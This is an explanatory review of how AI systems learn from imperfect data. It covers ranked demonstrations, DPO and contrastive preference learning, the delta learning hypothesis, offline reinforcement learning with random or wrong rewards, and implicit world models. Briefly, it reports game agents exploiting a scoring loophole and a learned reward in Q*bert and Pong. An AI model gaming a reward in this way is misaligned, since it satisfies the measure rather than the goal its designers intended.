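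| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

T-REX beat its best demonstration in seven of eight games, and D-REX did so in six of seven, as well as on two simulated walking robots. Each score for a learned player is the best of three training runs, which makes both methods look better than they typically are. The huge scores on Q*bert are also weaker evidence than they look. The T-REX player found a repeatable way to lure an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration had shown, and the learned reward tracked the true score poorly in that game. The D-REX player exploited a known loophole. In Pong, the T-REX reward favored long games with no clear winner.

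The demonstrations for T-REX came from a partly trained computer player, and the researchers ranked them by true score. When crowd workers ranked them instead, they ordered 63 to 88 percent of the pairs correctly, depending on the game, and T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of eight games. When the demonstrations were recordings of human novices, ranked by true score, T-REX beat the best human in three of five games.

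In the D-REX paper, Brown and colleagues also worked out a condition that guarantees an improvement on the demonstrator. The demonstrator must fall short of the best possible total reward by more than

policy error + 2 × (largest reward error) / (1 − γ).

The policy error measures how far the learner's behavior is from the best behavior, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before. With γ at 0.99, an error of 0.01 in the learned reward adds 2 to the demonstrator's required shortfall. A poor demonstrator is therefore easier to beat than a good one, and small errors in the reward quickly use up the room for improvement.

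The same paper explains why rankings narrow down the goal so fast. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, each comparison rules out every set of weights that would reverse it. Comparisons in random directions would halve the remaining possibilities each time, so seven of them would eliminate 99 percent. Real comparisons do not point in random directions. D-REX also depends on noise making behavior steadily worse. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), which proposes a different method for demonstrators of mixed skill, cautions that noise may not have this effect in more complex tasks.

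### Training a policy directly on comparisons

T-REX and D-REX first learn a reward and then run reinforcement learning on it. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) combines the two stages into one. The paper starts from a problem with comparing clips by their total reward. Suppose a robot earns a reward only when it reaches a goal, and it doesn't reach the goal in either of two clips. Both clips have a total reward of zero, even if the robot moves toward the goal in the first and away from it in the second, and a person would prefer the first.

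Hejna and colleagues therefore replaced the reward with the advantage A*(s, a), which measures how much worse action *a* is in situation *s* than acting optimally. Leaving aside the discounting of later steps, the probability that a judge prefers the first clip becomes

P = logistic(Σ A* over the preferred clip − Σ A* over the rejected clip).

The next step uses a result from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which the learner earns a bonus for keeping its choices varied. If α is the size of that bonus, the best policy π* satisfies

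π*(a|s) = exp(A*(s, a)/α), and therefore A*(s, a) = α log π*(a|s).

Substituting the second form into the first equation eliminates the advantage. What remains is a loss that contains only the policy being trained:

loss = −log logistic(α Σ log π(a|s) over the preferred clip − α Σ log π(a|s) over the rejected clip).

Training raises the probability of the actions in the preferred clip and lowers the probability of those in the rejected one, without needing a separate reward model. The method recovers the best policy exactly if it has unlimited comparisons from a judge who follows the assumed formula.

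Because probabilities must add up to one, lowering the probability of the actions in the rejected clip makes other actions more likely, and with limited data the loss does not specify which ones. Hejna and colleagues give an example with three actions, of which the data compare only the first two. If each of those two wins half the time, a policy with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 has the same loss as one with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The second policy usually chooses the third action, which nobody has judged.

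Their remedy multiplies the rejected clip's term by a number between 0 and 1, so that raising both clips' terms together reduces the loss. With a multiplier of 0.5 and α at 1, the loss for one comparison is 0.88 under the first policy and 1.43 under the second, up from 0.69 for both. This keeps the policy closer to actions that appear in the data.

The team tested the method on six simulated robot-arm tasks, using clips from policies that succeeded about half the time. It consistently outperformed cloning the best recorded runs, so its advantage didn't come only from picking out good examples. On five of the six tasks, with many comparisons per clip, it also beat methods that learned a reward first. But the judgments in these tests came from a computed expert that followed the method's own assumptions. With 100 or 500 real human judgments, the results were mixed. The method scored 109.1 against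 88.6 for its best rival on one dataset and 48.3 against 76.6 on another. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the person who judged the second dataset followed fixed rules that did not match the formula.

### The same idea for language models

Direct preference optimization (DPO) applies this approach to language models. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method shortly before contrastive preference learning appeared. Hejna and colleagues later showed that DPO is a special case of contrastive preference learning in which the whole answer counts as a single action and both answers respond to the same prompt.

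The derivation begins with the usual aim of preference training for language models. The model π should earn a high reward without moving far from a reference model π_ref, which is normally the model before preference training:

maximize average r(x, y) − β × (distance of π from π_ref).

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the answer, and β sets how strongly the reference model holds the new one back. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The policy that achieves the maximum is

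π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

It takes the reference model's probabilities and increases those of high-reward answers. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would require summing over every possible answer, which is hopelessly expensive. But solving the equation for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x),

and the Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards. Since both answers belong to the same prompt, Z(x) is the same for both and cancels. With *c* for the chosen answer and *r* for the rejected one, the loss is

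loss = −log logistic(β log[π(c|x)/π_ref(c|x)] − β log[π(r|x)/π_ref(r|x)]).

The quantity in the outer parentheses is the margin. At each step, training changes the model in the direction

β × logistic(−margin) × [∇ log π(c|x) − ∇ log π(r|x)],

where ∇ log π is the change that would raise an answer's probability fastest. The first term in the brackets is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answer. The second is supervised fine-tuning on the rejected answer with the sign reversed. If both answers start with the same sentence, that sentence's contributions cancel exactly, and the model learns only from what comes after. The factor logistic(−margin) starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the model learns to rank the pair correctly. When Rafailov and colleagues left this factor out, the model could degenerate.

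The margin can grow even when the chosen answer becomes less likely. Suppose training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one. The ratio of the two probabilities quadruples. It also quadruples if the chosen answer falls to half its original probability and the rejected one falls to an eighth. The loss is the same in both cases.

This happens in practice. *From r to Q* (2024) reports that when DPO follows supervised fine-tuning, the probabilities of both answers tend to fall while the margin between them grows. According to *SGDPO* (2025), the loss becomes more sensitive to the rejected answer's probability than to the chosen one's as training goes on. As with the three robot actions, the lost probability can go to answers outside the pair. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) identifies rejected answers that were already unlikely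 as a particular risk, because DPO keeps lowering their probability.

### Two weak answers and a stronger model

If only the difference matters, a model should be able to learn from answers worse than its own. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They proposed that preference training on some natural preference pairs improves a model even though the chosen answers are no better than what it can already produce, so copying them does not help.

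They took a public preference dataset and removed all answers from models about as strong as Llama 3.2 3B or stronger. They then trained two Llama models on the rest, either to copy the chosen answers or, using DPO, to prefer them over the rejected ones. The table gives averages over eight tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and programming.

| Model | Before training | After copying the weak answers | After preferring weak over weaker answers |
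|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

The larger model lost 7.8 points when it was trained to copy the chosen answers and gained 0.6 points when it was trained to compare the same answers with worse ones. The gain is small, and the model's programming score fell slightly, so the gap between the two kinds of training is the stronger finding.

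In a second experiment, the chosen answers came from the 8B model itself and the rejected ones from the 3B model, so no chosen answer could exceed what the 8B model could already do. Training on these pairs raised the 8B model's average score from 63.9 to 64.3. The average instead fell to 62.7 when the researchers trained the model to copy its own answers, and to 63.2 when they swapped the chosen and rejected labels.

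In the clearest demonstration, Geng and colleagues defined a better answer as one with more bold section headings, which are easy to count. Llama 3.2 3B normally wrote 5.9 of them per answer.

| Training of Llama 3.2 3B | Headings per answer afterward |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Copy answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| Copy answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Copy answers with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| Prefer 3 headings over 2 | 81.1 |
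| Prefer 2 headings over 3 | 1.1 |
| Prefer one answer with 3 headings over another with 3 | 6.1 |

Both answers in the successful pair had fewer headings than the model already produced, yet training the model to prefer three headings over two raised its count almost fourteenfold. The last two rows rule out the explanation that DPO simply encourages headings.

The trained model also overshot, making nearly every word a heading, which no reader would want. A preference for three headings over two is equally compatible with an ideal of three, ten or a thousand. The DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so it has no built-in stopping point. Developers have to limit the effect in other ways, such as a stronger pull toward the reference model, a shorter training run, or additional pairs in which an answer with too many headings loses.

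Geng and colleagues then tried the idea at a realistic scale, using Tülu 3, a family of openly documented language models built on Llama. Tülu 3's developers had collected answers to about 271,000 prompts for preference training from a range of models, some with more than 70 billion parameters, and paid roughly $10,000 for GPT-4o to judge them. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the 8B starting model but used only small models to write the answers. Instead of using a judge, they labeled the larger model's answer as chosen. The starting model averaged 57.2 on 11 tests.

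| Source of the preference pairs | Average of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Tülu's average after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B over Llama 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B over Qwen 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Qwen 3B over Qwen 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | various, mostly much stronger | 63.0 |

Training on the best cheap pairs worked as well as training on the expensive ones. GPT-4o's judgments matched the size-based labels 80.5 percent of the time, and replacing the labels with those judgments did not improve the results. The recipe also worked as well as the original data for a different model, OLMo 2 7B.

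Some of this improvement came on a test where Tülu still scored below the model that wrote its examples. The Qwen 3B model is about as good as Tülu's starting model on average but much better at competition mathematics, scoring 63.1 to the starting model's 31.2. Tülu's rise to 42.6 on that test could come from seeing good mathematics. Other results fit the hypothesis better. On a test of following precise instructions, Qwen 3B scores 64.0, and training on its answers raised Tülu from 71.3 to 78.6. On grade-school mathematics, Llama 3B scores 75.7, and training on its answers raised Tülu from 76.0 to 81.5.

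To find out how large the difference should be, the team trained Tülu on pairs from every combination of seven Qwen models. GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5. Larger rating gaps improved the results up to about 0.55 points, after which the benefit leveled off. The quality of the chosen answer mattered less, but it did matter when the model that wrote it was much weaker than Tülu. Two combinations made Tülu worse. In both, the largest Qwen model wrote the chosen answers and another strong one, with 14 or 32 billion parameters, wrote the rejected ones. The probabilities of both answers fell during this training. Geng and colleagues suspect that Tülu was learning to avoid rejected answers that were better than its own.

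### Why the direction can be right when both teachers are poor

Geng and colleagues also proved that the effect can occur in logistic regression, a simple method that sorts points into two classes on either side of a flat boundary. In their setting, the true boundary and every model each correspond to a direction in *d*-dimensional space. A model's error rate is the angle between its direction and the true one, divided by 180 degrees. A model that is 36 degrees off is therefore right 80 percent of the time.

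A strong and a weak teacher each label every point as 0 or 1, and the student learns to prefer the stronger teacher's label. If y_c and y_r are the two labels for a point *x*, the student's direction changes in proportion to (y_c − y_r)x. This is zero when the teachers agree, so the student learns only from their disagreements. Averaged over all points, the change is proportional to

v = θ_c − θ_r,

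where θ_c and θ_r are the directions of the stronger and the weaker teacher, both scaled to length one. Let a_c, a_r and a₀ be the cosines of the angles that the stronger teacher, the weaker teacher and the student make with the truth. A higher cosine means higher accuracy. The part of *v* that points toward the truth has length a_c − a_r, which is positive whenever the first teacher is more accurate than the second, however bad both are.

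The rest of *v* reflects the teachers' errors. It does harm if it lines up with the student's own errors. Training improves the student at first if

(a_c − a_r)(1 − a₀²) − a₀ × (overlap between *v* and the student's errors) > 0.

In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are almost at right angles to each other, so they usually overlap little. When the number of dimensions, *d*, exceeds 2,000, at least 90 percent of teacher pairs with accuracies of 70 and 60 percent can improve a student that is 80 percent accurate.

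The theorem guarantees an improvement but not a large one. If all the errors in this example are unrelated, the formulas imply that the student's accuracy peaks at about 80.2 percent. With endless training, the student's direction would approach *v*, and its accuracy would fall to about 57 percent, below that of both teachers. Training therefore has to stop early, but the comparisons do not show when.

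The outcome is much better if the teachers share a fault. Suppose both err on the same side of the truth, the weaker teacher by 72 degrees and the stronger by 54. The direction *v* is then 27 degrees from the truth, and a student that follows it to the end is 85 percent accurate. As on the map, the shared fault largely cancels. Two models from the same family plausibly share many faults, which might be one reason Geng and colleagues' pairs worked so well. However, language models are far more complicated than this setting, and the proof uses a simpler loss than DPO.

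### What else differs between two answers

Later work has confirmed the main effect and found exceptions to it. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) describes a test on long chains of reasoning in which a 7B model wrote the chosen answers and a 3B model wrote the rejected ones. Copying the 7B model's answers made the student worse, but learning to prefer them to the 3B model's improved its reasoning.

*From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) presents a method that combines what a model learns from several sets of weak pairs. In the underlying experiments, pairs from two families of models trained to search for information, ZeroSearch and SSRL, did not improve a stronger student, even though in the ZeroSearch pairs a 7B model wrote the chosen answers and a 3B model the rejected ones. A larger model's answers are also not always better. In the paper's other pairs, comparison with known answers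 could separate the two responses only about a fifth of the time, mostly because both were wrong. When it could, the larger model was right in 84.5 to 89.1 percent of cases on search tasks but only about two thirds on reasoning tasks.

A more basic problem is that the label does not identify which difference between the two answers matters, as with the two replies about South Africa's president. If one model always writes the chosen answers and another always writes the rejected ones, any habit that distinguishes the two models predicts the label, even if it has nothing to do with quality. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) analyzes this case. A habit can mislead the student even if it balances out over the whole dataset. If the stronger model uses more headings than the weaker one in mathematics and fewer in conversation, the average difference may be zero, but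 the student can still learn two irrelevant rules, to use more headings in mathematics and fewer in conversation.

Geng and colleagues' own data contain such differences. In their best set of pairs, the chosen answers averaged 709 tokens (words or parts of words) and the rejected ones 777, so brevity was a clue to the label. A more serious difference is that Qwen 3B is easier to prompt into harmful answers than Qwen 1.5B, with average resistance scores of 57.6 and 71.1 on three tests. Preferring the larger model's answers therefore meant preferring those of the less safe model. Training on these pairs reduced Tülu's resistance from 90.1 to 74.7. The original Tülu 3 data also reduced it, to 79.1, so the prompts may account for much of the drop.

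## The view that poor data teach how the world works, not what to aim for

Many researchers in robotics and offline reinforcement learning avoid the ambiguity of preference labels by using poor data only to learn the effects of actions. They supply the goal separately, as a reward, much as the photographs supplied it to the rope-handling robot.

The data in offline reinforcement learning are usually records of the form

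(s, a, r, s′),

where action *a* in situation *s* earned reward *r* and led to situation *s′*. Without the reward, what remains is a transition, which is accurate whatever anybody wants. A robot that knocks over a cup by accident produces as good a record of what happens to the cup as one that does so on purpose. Developers can often work out the reward afterward, from the situation and the action, and attach it to old recordings.

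### Assembling a path from random walks

Suppose that a few paths connect six places, and that somebody wants to get from S to G. A walker who chose every turn at random left three recordings:

- S → C → S → A → C
- C → A → B → D → B → A
- D → B → D → B → G

None of them contains the shortest route, S → A → B → G. The first starts at S but never gets beyond A, and the only one that reaches G starts at D and doubles back on the way.

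Behavior cloning would copy how often the walker made each move. The walker went to A one of the two times it left S, to B one of the two times it left A, and to G one of the four times it left B. A clone therefore has a 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/16 chance of taking the shortest route, and needs 16 moves on average to reach G.

Reinforcement learning can find the shortest route in the same recordings by using value backups. Let Q(s, a) be the value of a move, meaning the total reward a learner can expect if it makes that move and then continues as well as possible. A backup sets

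Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (highest Q among the recorded moves from s′),

where γ makes later rewards count for less. Let the reward be 1 for entering G and 0 for every other move, and let γ be 0.9. All values start at zero, and each round updates every recorded move.

| Move | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B → G | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A → B | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| S → A | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
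| S → C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.73 |

Each round carries the value of the goal one move further back. After four rounds, a learner that always picks the most valuable move goes from S to A to B to G. It has taken one piece of the route from each recording, which researchers call stitching.

The same recordings work for other goals. If the reward moves to C, the backups produce the route D → B → A → C, which isn't in any single recording either. But if the walker had never happened to step from B to G, no calculation could have found a route to G.

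Real problems have too many situations to list in a table, so a neural network estimates the values, including those of actions that nobody recorded. Some of these estimates are too high, and each backup tends to select them because it takes the highest value available. Trial and error would expose the mistake, but an offline learner can't try anything. Most offline methods are therefore pessimistic. They lower the estimated value of an action by a penalty that is larger when the data contain less information about it. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary reinforcement learning, which often raises uncertain values to encourage exploration.

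Suppose one action earned 0.8 on average in 400 trials and another earned 1.0 in a single trial. A penalty of 1/√n, where *n* is the number of trials, lowers the first to 0.75 and the second to 0. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that without a penalty, a learner needs enough trials of every action, because a bad one might look good by luck. The penalty reduces this requirement to good coverage of the best action.

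### Exploring first and choosing the goal later

Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, tested whether data collected with no particular task in mind could be used to learn several tasks. In their procedure, ExORL, a program explores a simulated environment without any reward, the researchers attach the reward for a chosen task to every record, and an offline method learns from the labeled data. Each dataset normally held a million steps.

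A simulated two-legged walker trained on one such reward-free dataset learned to stand and walk almost perfectly, and to run moderately well. The researchers compared this dataset with the saved experience of an ordinary learner that had been practicing standing. Training on the reward-free data gave results 106 percent better on average across four tasks (standing, walking, running and flipping). The standing data worked well for learning to stand but transferred poorly to the other tasks.

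Eight of the nine collection methods sought out novelty or variety rather than acting at random. On the walker, the three that the researchers highlighted did much better than random actions. But when a robot arm had to reach for something, random actions gave the best data, because they kept the arm near where it started while the other methods drove it into useless positions outside its workspace.

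TD3, a learning method with no pessimism or other safeguard for offline use, usually beat three methods designed for offline data. Yarats and colleagues suspect this is because varied data leave fewer gaps across which the network must extrapolate. *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found a similar pattern in 6,750 training runs. It measured a dataset's coverage by counting distinct pairs of situation and action, and its quality by the average total reward. Methods without safeguards needed high coverage, behavior cloning needed high quality, and methods that kept the learner close to the recorded behavior could do well with either.

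### When noisy data beat an expert's

A developer who can get expert demonstrations might still prefer to copy them. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?*, compared the guarantees for the two approaches. Let *N* be the number of records, |S| the number of possible situations and *H* the effective length of the task. Let *C* measure how poorly the data cover what the best policy does, with *C* equal to 1 for data from the best policy itself. If no attempt can earn a total reward above 1, the shortfall from the best policy is at most about

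- (C − 1)H/2 + |S|H/N for behavior cloning;
- √(C|S|H/N) + C|S|H/N for pessimistic offline reinforcement learning.

When the data are imperfect, *C* is above 1. In that case, the first term for cloning stays constant as the number of records, *N*, grows, while both terms for reinforcement learning shrink. More data can therefore make up for poor quality if the records include rewards, but not if the learner only copies the data.

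Kumar and colleagues also showed that noisy data can be better than the same amount of expert data, provided everything the best policy does more than rarely also appears often enough in the noisy data. The upper bound on the shortfall then grows only with the square root of the task's length, while the bound for cloning an expert grows in proportion to the length.

The table shows success rates on three simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles drawers and objects. The noisy data came from a scripted expert with added noise and included failed attempts.

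| Task | Copying expert data | Reinforcement learning on expert data | Reinforcement learning on noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick, place, open, grasp | 14.5% | 23.5% | 85.7% |
| Close, open, grasp | 17.4% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Open, grasp | 33.2% | 51.9% | 92.4% |

The likely reason is that an expert seldom makes mistakes, so a model trained to copy the expert soon reaches unfamiliar situations after a small error. Noisy recordings include many such situations, and the rewards show which actions lead to recovery.

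The advantage has limits. Kumar and colleagues proved that when the expert data are perfect and the starting conditions don't change, no offline method can, without further assumptions, guarantee a better result than copying. Their reinforcement learning method needed careful tuning, and without it did worse than copying on two of the three arm tasks, even with the same expert data. And a noisy expert still aims for the goal, so these results don't show that random data would have been enough.

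### Planning from random exploration

*Learning to Plan from Random Exploration* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows how much can be learned from random data. The study was inspired by a 1930 experiment by Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik, in which rats wandered through a maze for ten days without finding any food at the end. Once the experimenters added food, these rats soon took almost as few wrong turns as rats that had found food there from the start.

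Kong and colleagues let a simulated agent move at random through a maze and trained two models on the recordings. One predicts the result of a single move. The other learns to tell pairs of observations that really occurred τ steps apart from pairs put together by chance. This amounts to estimating

log [P(y, τ steps after x) / P(y)],

or how much more likely a random walk is to be at *y* if it was at *x* τ steps earlier. Neither model contains a goal. At test time, the agent gets one, predicts the outcome of each possible move, and chooses the move after which a random walk would be most likely to end up at the goal. It then observes where it is and repeats the calculation, without any further training.

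The agent can benefit from the statistics of a random walk without imitating it. A goal just behind a wall gets a low score at small values of τ because a random walk rarely gets around the wall that quickly. A goal farther away along an open corridor can score higher. Scores at small values of τ therefore reflect the true walking distance, while scores at large values show which areas connect. The main version of the planner uses whichever value shows the largest improvement.

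This planner solved 92 percent of the standard tasks in a large maze and 76 percent in a giant one. With random data, the best of four existing offline reinforcement learning methods solved 49 percent in the large maze and 2 percent in the giant one. The comparison somewhat favors the planner, which learned from four million moves between neighboring points on a grid, while the other methods learned from one million finer random actions. When it learned from one million grid moves, the planner still solved 91 percent of the tasks in the large maze but only 49 percent in the giant one.

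Success depended greatly on how much of the maze the random walk covered. When Kong and colleagues confined the walk to a quarter of the large maze, the success rate fell to 9 percent, and with three quarters it was 56 percent. Repetition also helped. The planner trained on a walk of 100,000 steps solved only 45 percent of the tasks, even though that walk had already passed each spot in the large maze about 136 times.

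Random exploration also covers distance slowly. The typical distance from the starting point grows with the square root of the number of steps, so getting twice as far takes four times as many steps. Random exploration does much worse on tasks that require a precise sequence. If a task needs 20 correct choices in a row and each has four options, a random attempt succeeds about once in a trillion tries. For this reason, the researchers used noisy expert data instead of random data for a task in which a robot arm moves a cube. The planner succeeded 90.8 percent of the time with noisy data alone, 87.6 percent with expert data alone, and 93.3 percent with a mixture that was one quarter expert data.

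### Random drives through Manhattan

Random experience can even help a model that only predicts what comes next. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used the kind of network behind language models to predict a taxi's next turn in Manhattan. Each training sequence listed the origin, the destination and then the turns as compass directions. One model learned from shortest routes, a second from the shortest routes on maps with altered street lengths, and a third from random walks. Every sequence ended at the listed destination, so a random walk also showed a way to get there, though usually a roundabout one.

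The researchers then tested the models on detours. At each turn, there was a set probability that they would replace the model's choice with a random legal turn. The table shows the percentage of routes that stayed on real streets and reached the destination.

| Training data | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest routes on altered maps | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
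| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

Without detours, the shortest-route model found the true shortest route 97 percent of the time. But its training data included few taxis that were off course, and wrong turns at one in every ten places made almost all of its routes fail.

The three models were trained on different amounts of data. The random walks contained about 39 times as many turns as the shortest routes, and the shortest-route model was also smaller. The model trained on altered maps is a fairer comparison, because it was as large as the random-walk model and processed nearly twice as much data, counting repeated passes. It did no better with detours than the shortest-route model, so the amount of training probably doesn't explain the difference. But the random walks contained nearly three times as many distinct sequences, which might explain some of it.

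Vafa and colleagues nevertheless concluded that even the random-walk model lacked a coherent map. The street plan they reconstructed from its routes included impossible streets. In half of the cases they tested, the model also treated two routes to the same intersection as if they allowed different continuations.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the same models and reached a different conclusion. They fitted probes, simple formulas that read a quantity from a network's internal activity, and tested them at intersections left out of the fitting. The probes identified the taxi's current position with over 99 percent accuracy in the random-walk models, compared with 50.3 percent in the model trained on shortest routes and 33.2 percent in the one trained on altered maps.

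Vafa and colleagues' own probe, which had seen all the intersections, read the taxi's position correctly in 91 and 92 percent of cases for the shortest-route models, so the two figures above don't mean that those models had lost track of the taxi half the time or more. The shortest-route models seem to represent position less consistently than the random-walk model, so a formula that works at some intersections fails at others. The researchers also changed the encoded position to test whether a model would choose a turn that suited the new place. The random-walk model did so in most trials for 94 percent of intersections, compared with 15 to 17 percent for the other two models.

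Beckmann and colleagues also found a separate signal for the direction of the destination, which they call a goal compass. When they removed it from the random-walk model, the model still made legal turns but seldom reached distant destinations. Both shortest-route models also had a goal compass, despite their poor maps, so direct routes had taught them which way to head but little about the streets.

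The impossible streets had another cause. On long rides, the signal for the current position weakened, and the model then sometimes confused one intersection with another. Destinations were typically 32 moves away in the test, compared with 9 in training. Strengthening the correct signal raised success on a severe detour test from 63.1 to 71.9 percent.

### Good behavior from wrong rewards

If data only show how the world works and the reward supplies the goal, training with a wrong reward should produce wrong behavior. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that it often doesn't. They replaced the true rewards in standard datasets with zeros, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with the true rewards multiplied by −1. On datasets from a simulated one-legged robot that should hop forward quickly without falling, agents trained with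 wrong rewards often hopped better than the policy that had collected the data, and sometimes better than agents trained with the true reward.

Li and colleagues explain this with a small grid that contains a key and some lava. Touching the key earns 1, and touching the lava earns −1. A recording ends at once if the agent touches the lava and otherwise runs until time is up. An agent that reaches the key can stay there indefinitely. The recordings are of mixed quality, and behavior cloning fails on them. A pessimistic learner goes to the key whether it is trained with the zero, random or negated rewards.

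Some invented numbers show how this can happen. An episode lasts 50 steps, and the learner assumes the worst possible reward, −1, for every step after a recording breaks off. It also subtracts a penalty of 1/√n for each recorded step, where *n* is the number of times that step occurs in the data. Ordinary steps occur 25 times each, so their penalty is 0.2. Staying at the key occurs 10,000 times, because every successful recording adds many such steps, so its penalty is 0.01.

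| Course of action | True rewards | Zero rewards | Negated rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the key in 10 steps and stay | −1.4 | −2.4 | −3.4 |
| Wander for 50 steps | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Hit the lava after 5 steps | −47 | −46 | −45 |

The key is best in all three columns. With negated rewards, the learner gains 1 point from the lava but loses 45 for the 45 missing steps. Random rewards add about 0.5 to each recorded step, which helps the two long courses equally and the lava hardly at all.

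In general, a sufficiently pessimistic method behaves as if it were solving a constrained problem:

maximize the total of the given reward, while staying within the data.

Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct, although it is only a by-product of the penalties. It applies to the whole future course, not just the next step. Beside the lava, a model that copies the recordings may step toward it because they include that step, while a pessimistic learner also takes into account that the recordings end there.

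Staying within the data leads to good behavior only if the data have what Li and colleagues call a positive bias. Some policies do as well as possible by the wrong reward while staying within the data. The bias is strong if even the worst of these policies earns only slightly less true reward than the best policy. Expert data meet this condition, because the only way to stay within them is to act like the expert. Mediocre data can meet it too, if longer recordings tend to show better behavior. The hopping robot's data have this property, since a recording ends when the robot falls. When training with wrong rewards, the researchers also deleted the final step of each recording that ended in a fall, so that the fall itself lay outside the data.

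The data therefore contained information about the goal, which came from the people who decided when to stop a recording and which behavior to record. The random rope recordings involved no such selection. This explanation also doesn't cover language models that improve with random rewards, since they generate new answers during training rather than staying within a fixed set of recordings.

Across about 16,000 trained agents, training with wrong rewards failed where the theory predicted it would. In data from a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, every recording lasts 1,000 steps, however badly the robot runs. On most of these datasets, agents trained with wrong rewards did no better than agents trained only to imitate the data. The learning method also mattered. Two provably pessimistic methods were the most reliable, while CQL, a popular method, almost always failed with wrong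 rewards on a walking robot. A policy conditioned on a desired score hardly responded to the rewards.

These findings complicate earlier evidence that reinforcement learning can make good use of poor data. A high score may come from the reward or merely from staying within favorable recordings. Li and colleagues suggest training with the three wrong rewards as a control and estimating the bias as

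best possible score / (best possible score − lowest score with a wrong reward).

If the best possible score is 100 and the worst of the three agents scores 80, the estimate is 5. If that agent scores 0, the estimate is 1, and good results with the true reward must come partly from the reward. The study by Kumar and colleagues came out before this proposal, so it is unclear how much of their noisy data's advantage depended on how the recordings ended.

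### Wide coverage makes the reward matter more

The six places from the earlier example show why wide coverage has both benefits and drawbacks. Suppose the only recordings are of an expert who walks S → A → B → G and stays there. A pessimistic learner goes to G even if the reward is zero or negated, because the recordings show no alternative. But if the goal changes to C, these recordings are useless.

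With the three random walks, the learner can reach any of the six places. It finds its way to C if somebody correctly attaches the reward there. But if somebody attaches the reward to D by mistake, the learner takes the shortest route to D, and nothing in the data prevents this.

In Li and colleagues' experiments, some datasets for the hopping and walking robots combined recordings from many policies. These showed several ways to keep going without falling, not all of them good, and agents trained on them with wrong rewards generally did worse than agents trained with the true one. On a HalfCheetah dataset that mixed mediocre and expert runs, performance declined as the rewards departed further from the true ones. The exploratory data of Yarats and colleagues are a more extreme case. They served several tasks because they favored none of them, and TD3 had no pessimism to keep it near the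 recorded behavior, so little would have counteracted a mistake in the reward.

How varied the data should be therefore depends on how much developers trust the reward. If they can state exactly what they want, as in a maze with a marked destination, random and failed attempts add useful coverage. If they can't, it may be safer to collect less varied data and leave out whatever the agent should avoid. Li and colleagues tried this on a set of simulated safety tasks by deleting every step that violated a safety rule. Two ordinary pessimistic methods then performed about as well as the best specialized safety methods, which had used all the data. The resulting agents also mostly followed the rules, except on one group of tasks that was hard for other methods too. Gao and colleagues recommended the opposite approach, which is to keep recorded crashes and give them a large negative reward.

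Leaving examples out can also mislead a learner. Li and colleagues warn that if the data are biased against the intended behavior, even the right reward may not produce it. For example, if recordings stop as soon as a robot succeeds, and nothing marks the ending as a success, a pessimistic learner would avoid succeeding just as it avoided the lava.

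## The view that poor examples bring out abilities the model already has

A pessimistic learner can do well with a wrong reward if its recordings already favor good behavior. A language model can also draw on its earlier training on an enormous amount of text, and it may be capable of things it seldom does when asked. Some researchers therefore hold that poor examples work mainly by elicitation, which is training that brings out an ability the model already has rather than teaching a new one. On this view, even a wrong example can make the model more likely to use what it knows.

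### Random labels in prompts

Early evidence came from prompts with labeled examples. A prompt might contain several film reviews, each followed by the word "positive" or "negative", and end with an unlabeled review. A language model will usually supply the missing label, without any change to its parameters. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the labels in such prompts with random ones. Performance barely fell across 12 models, including GPT-3, on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. The examples helped mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the format. Apparently the models could already do the tasks and needed the examples only to identify them.

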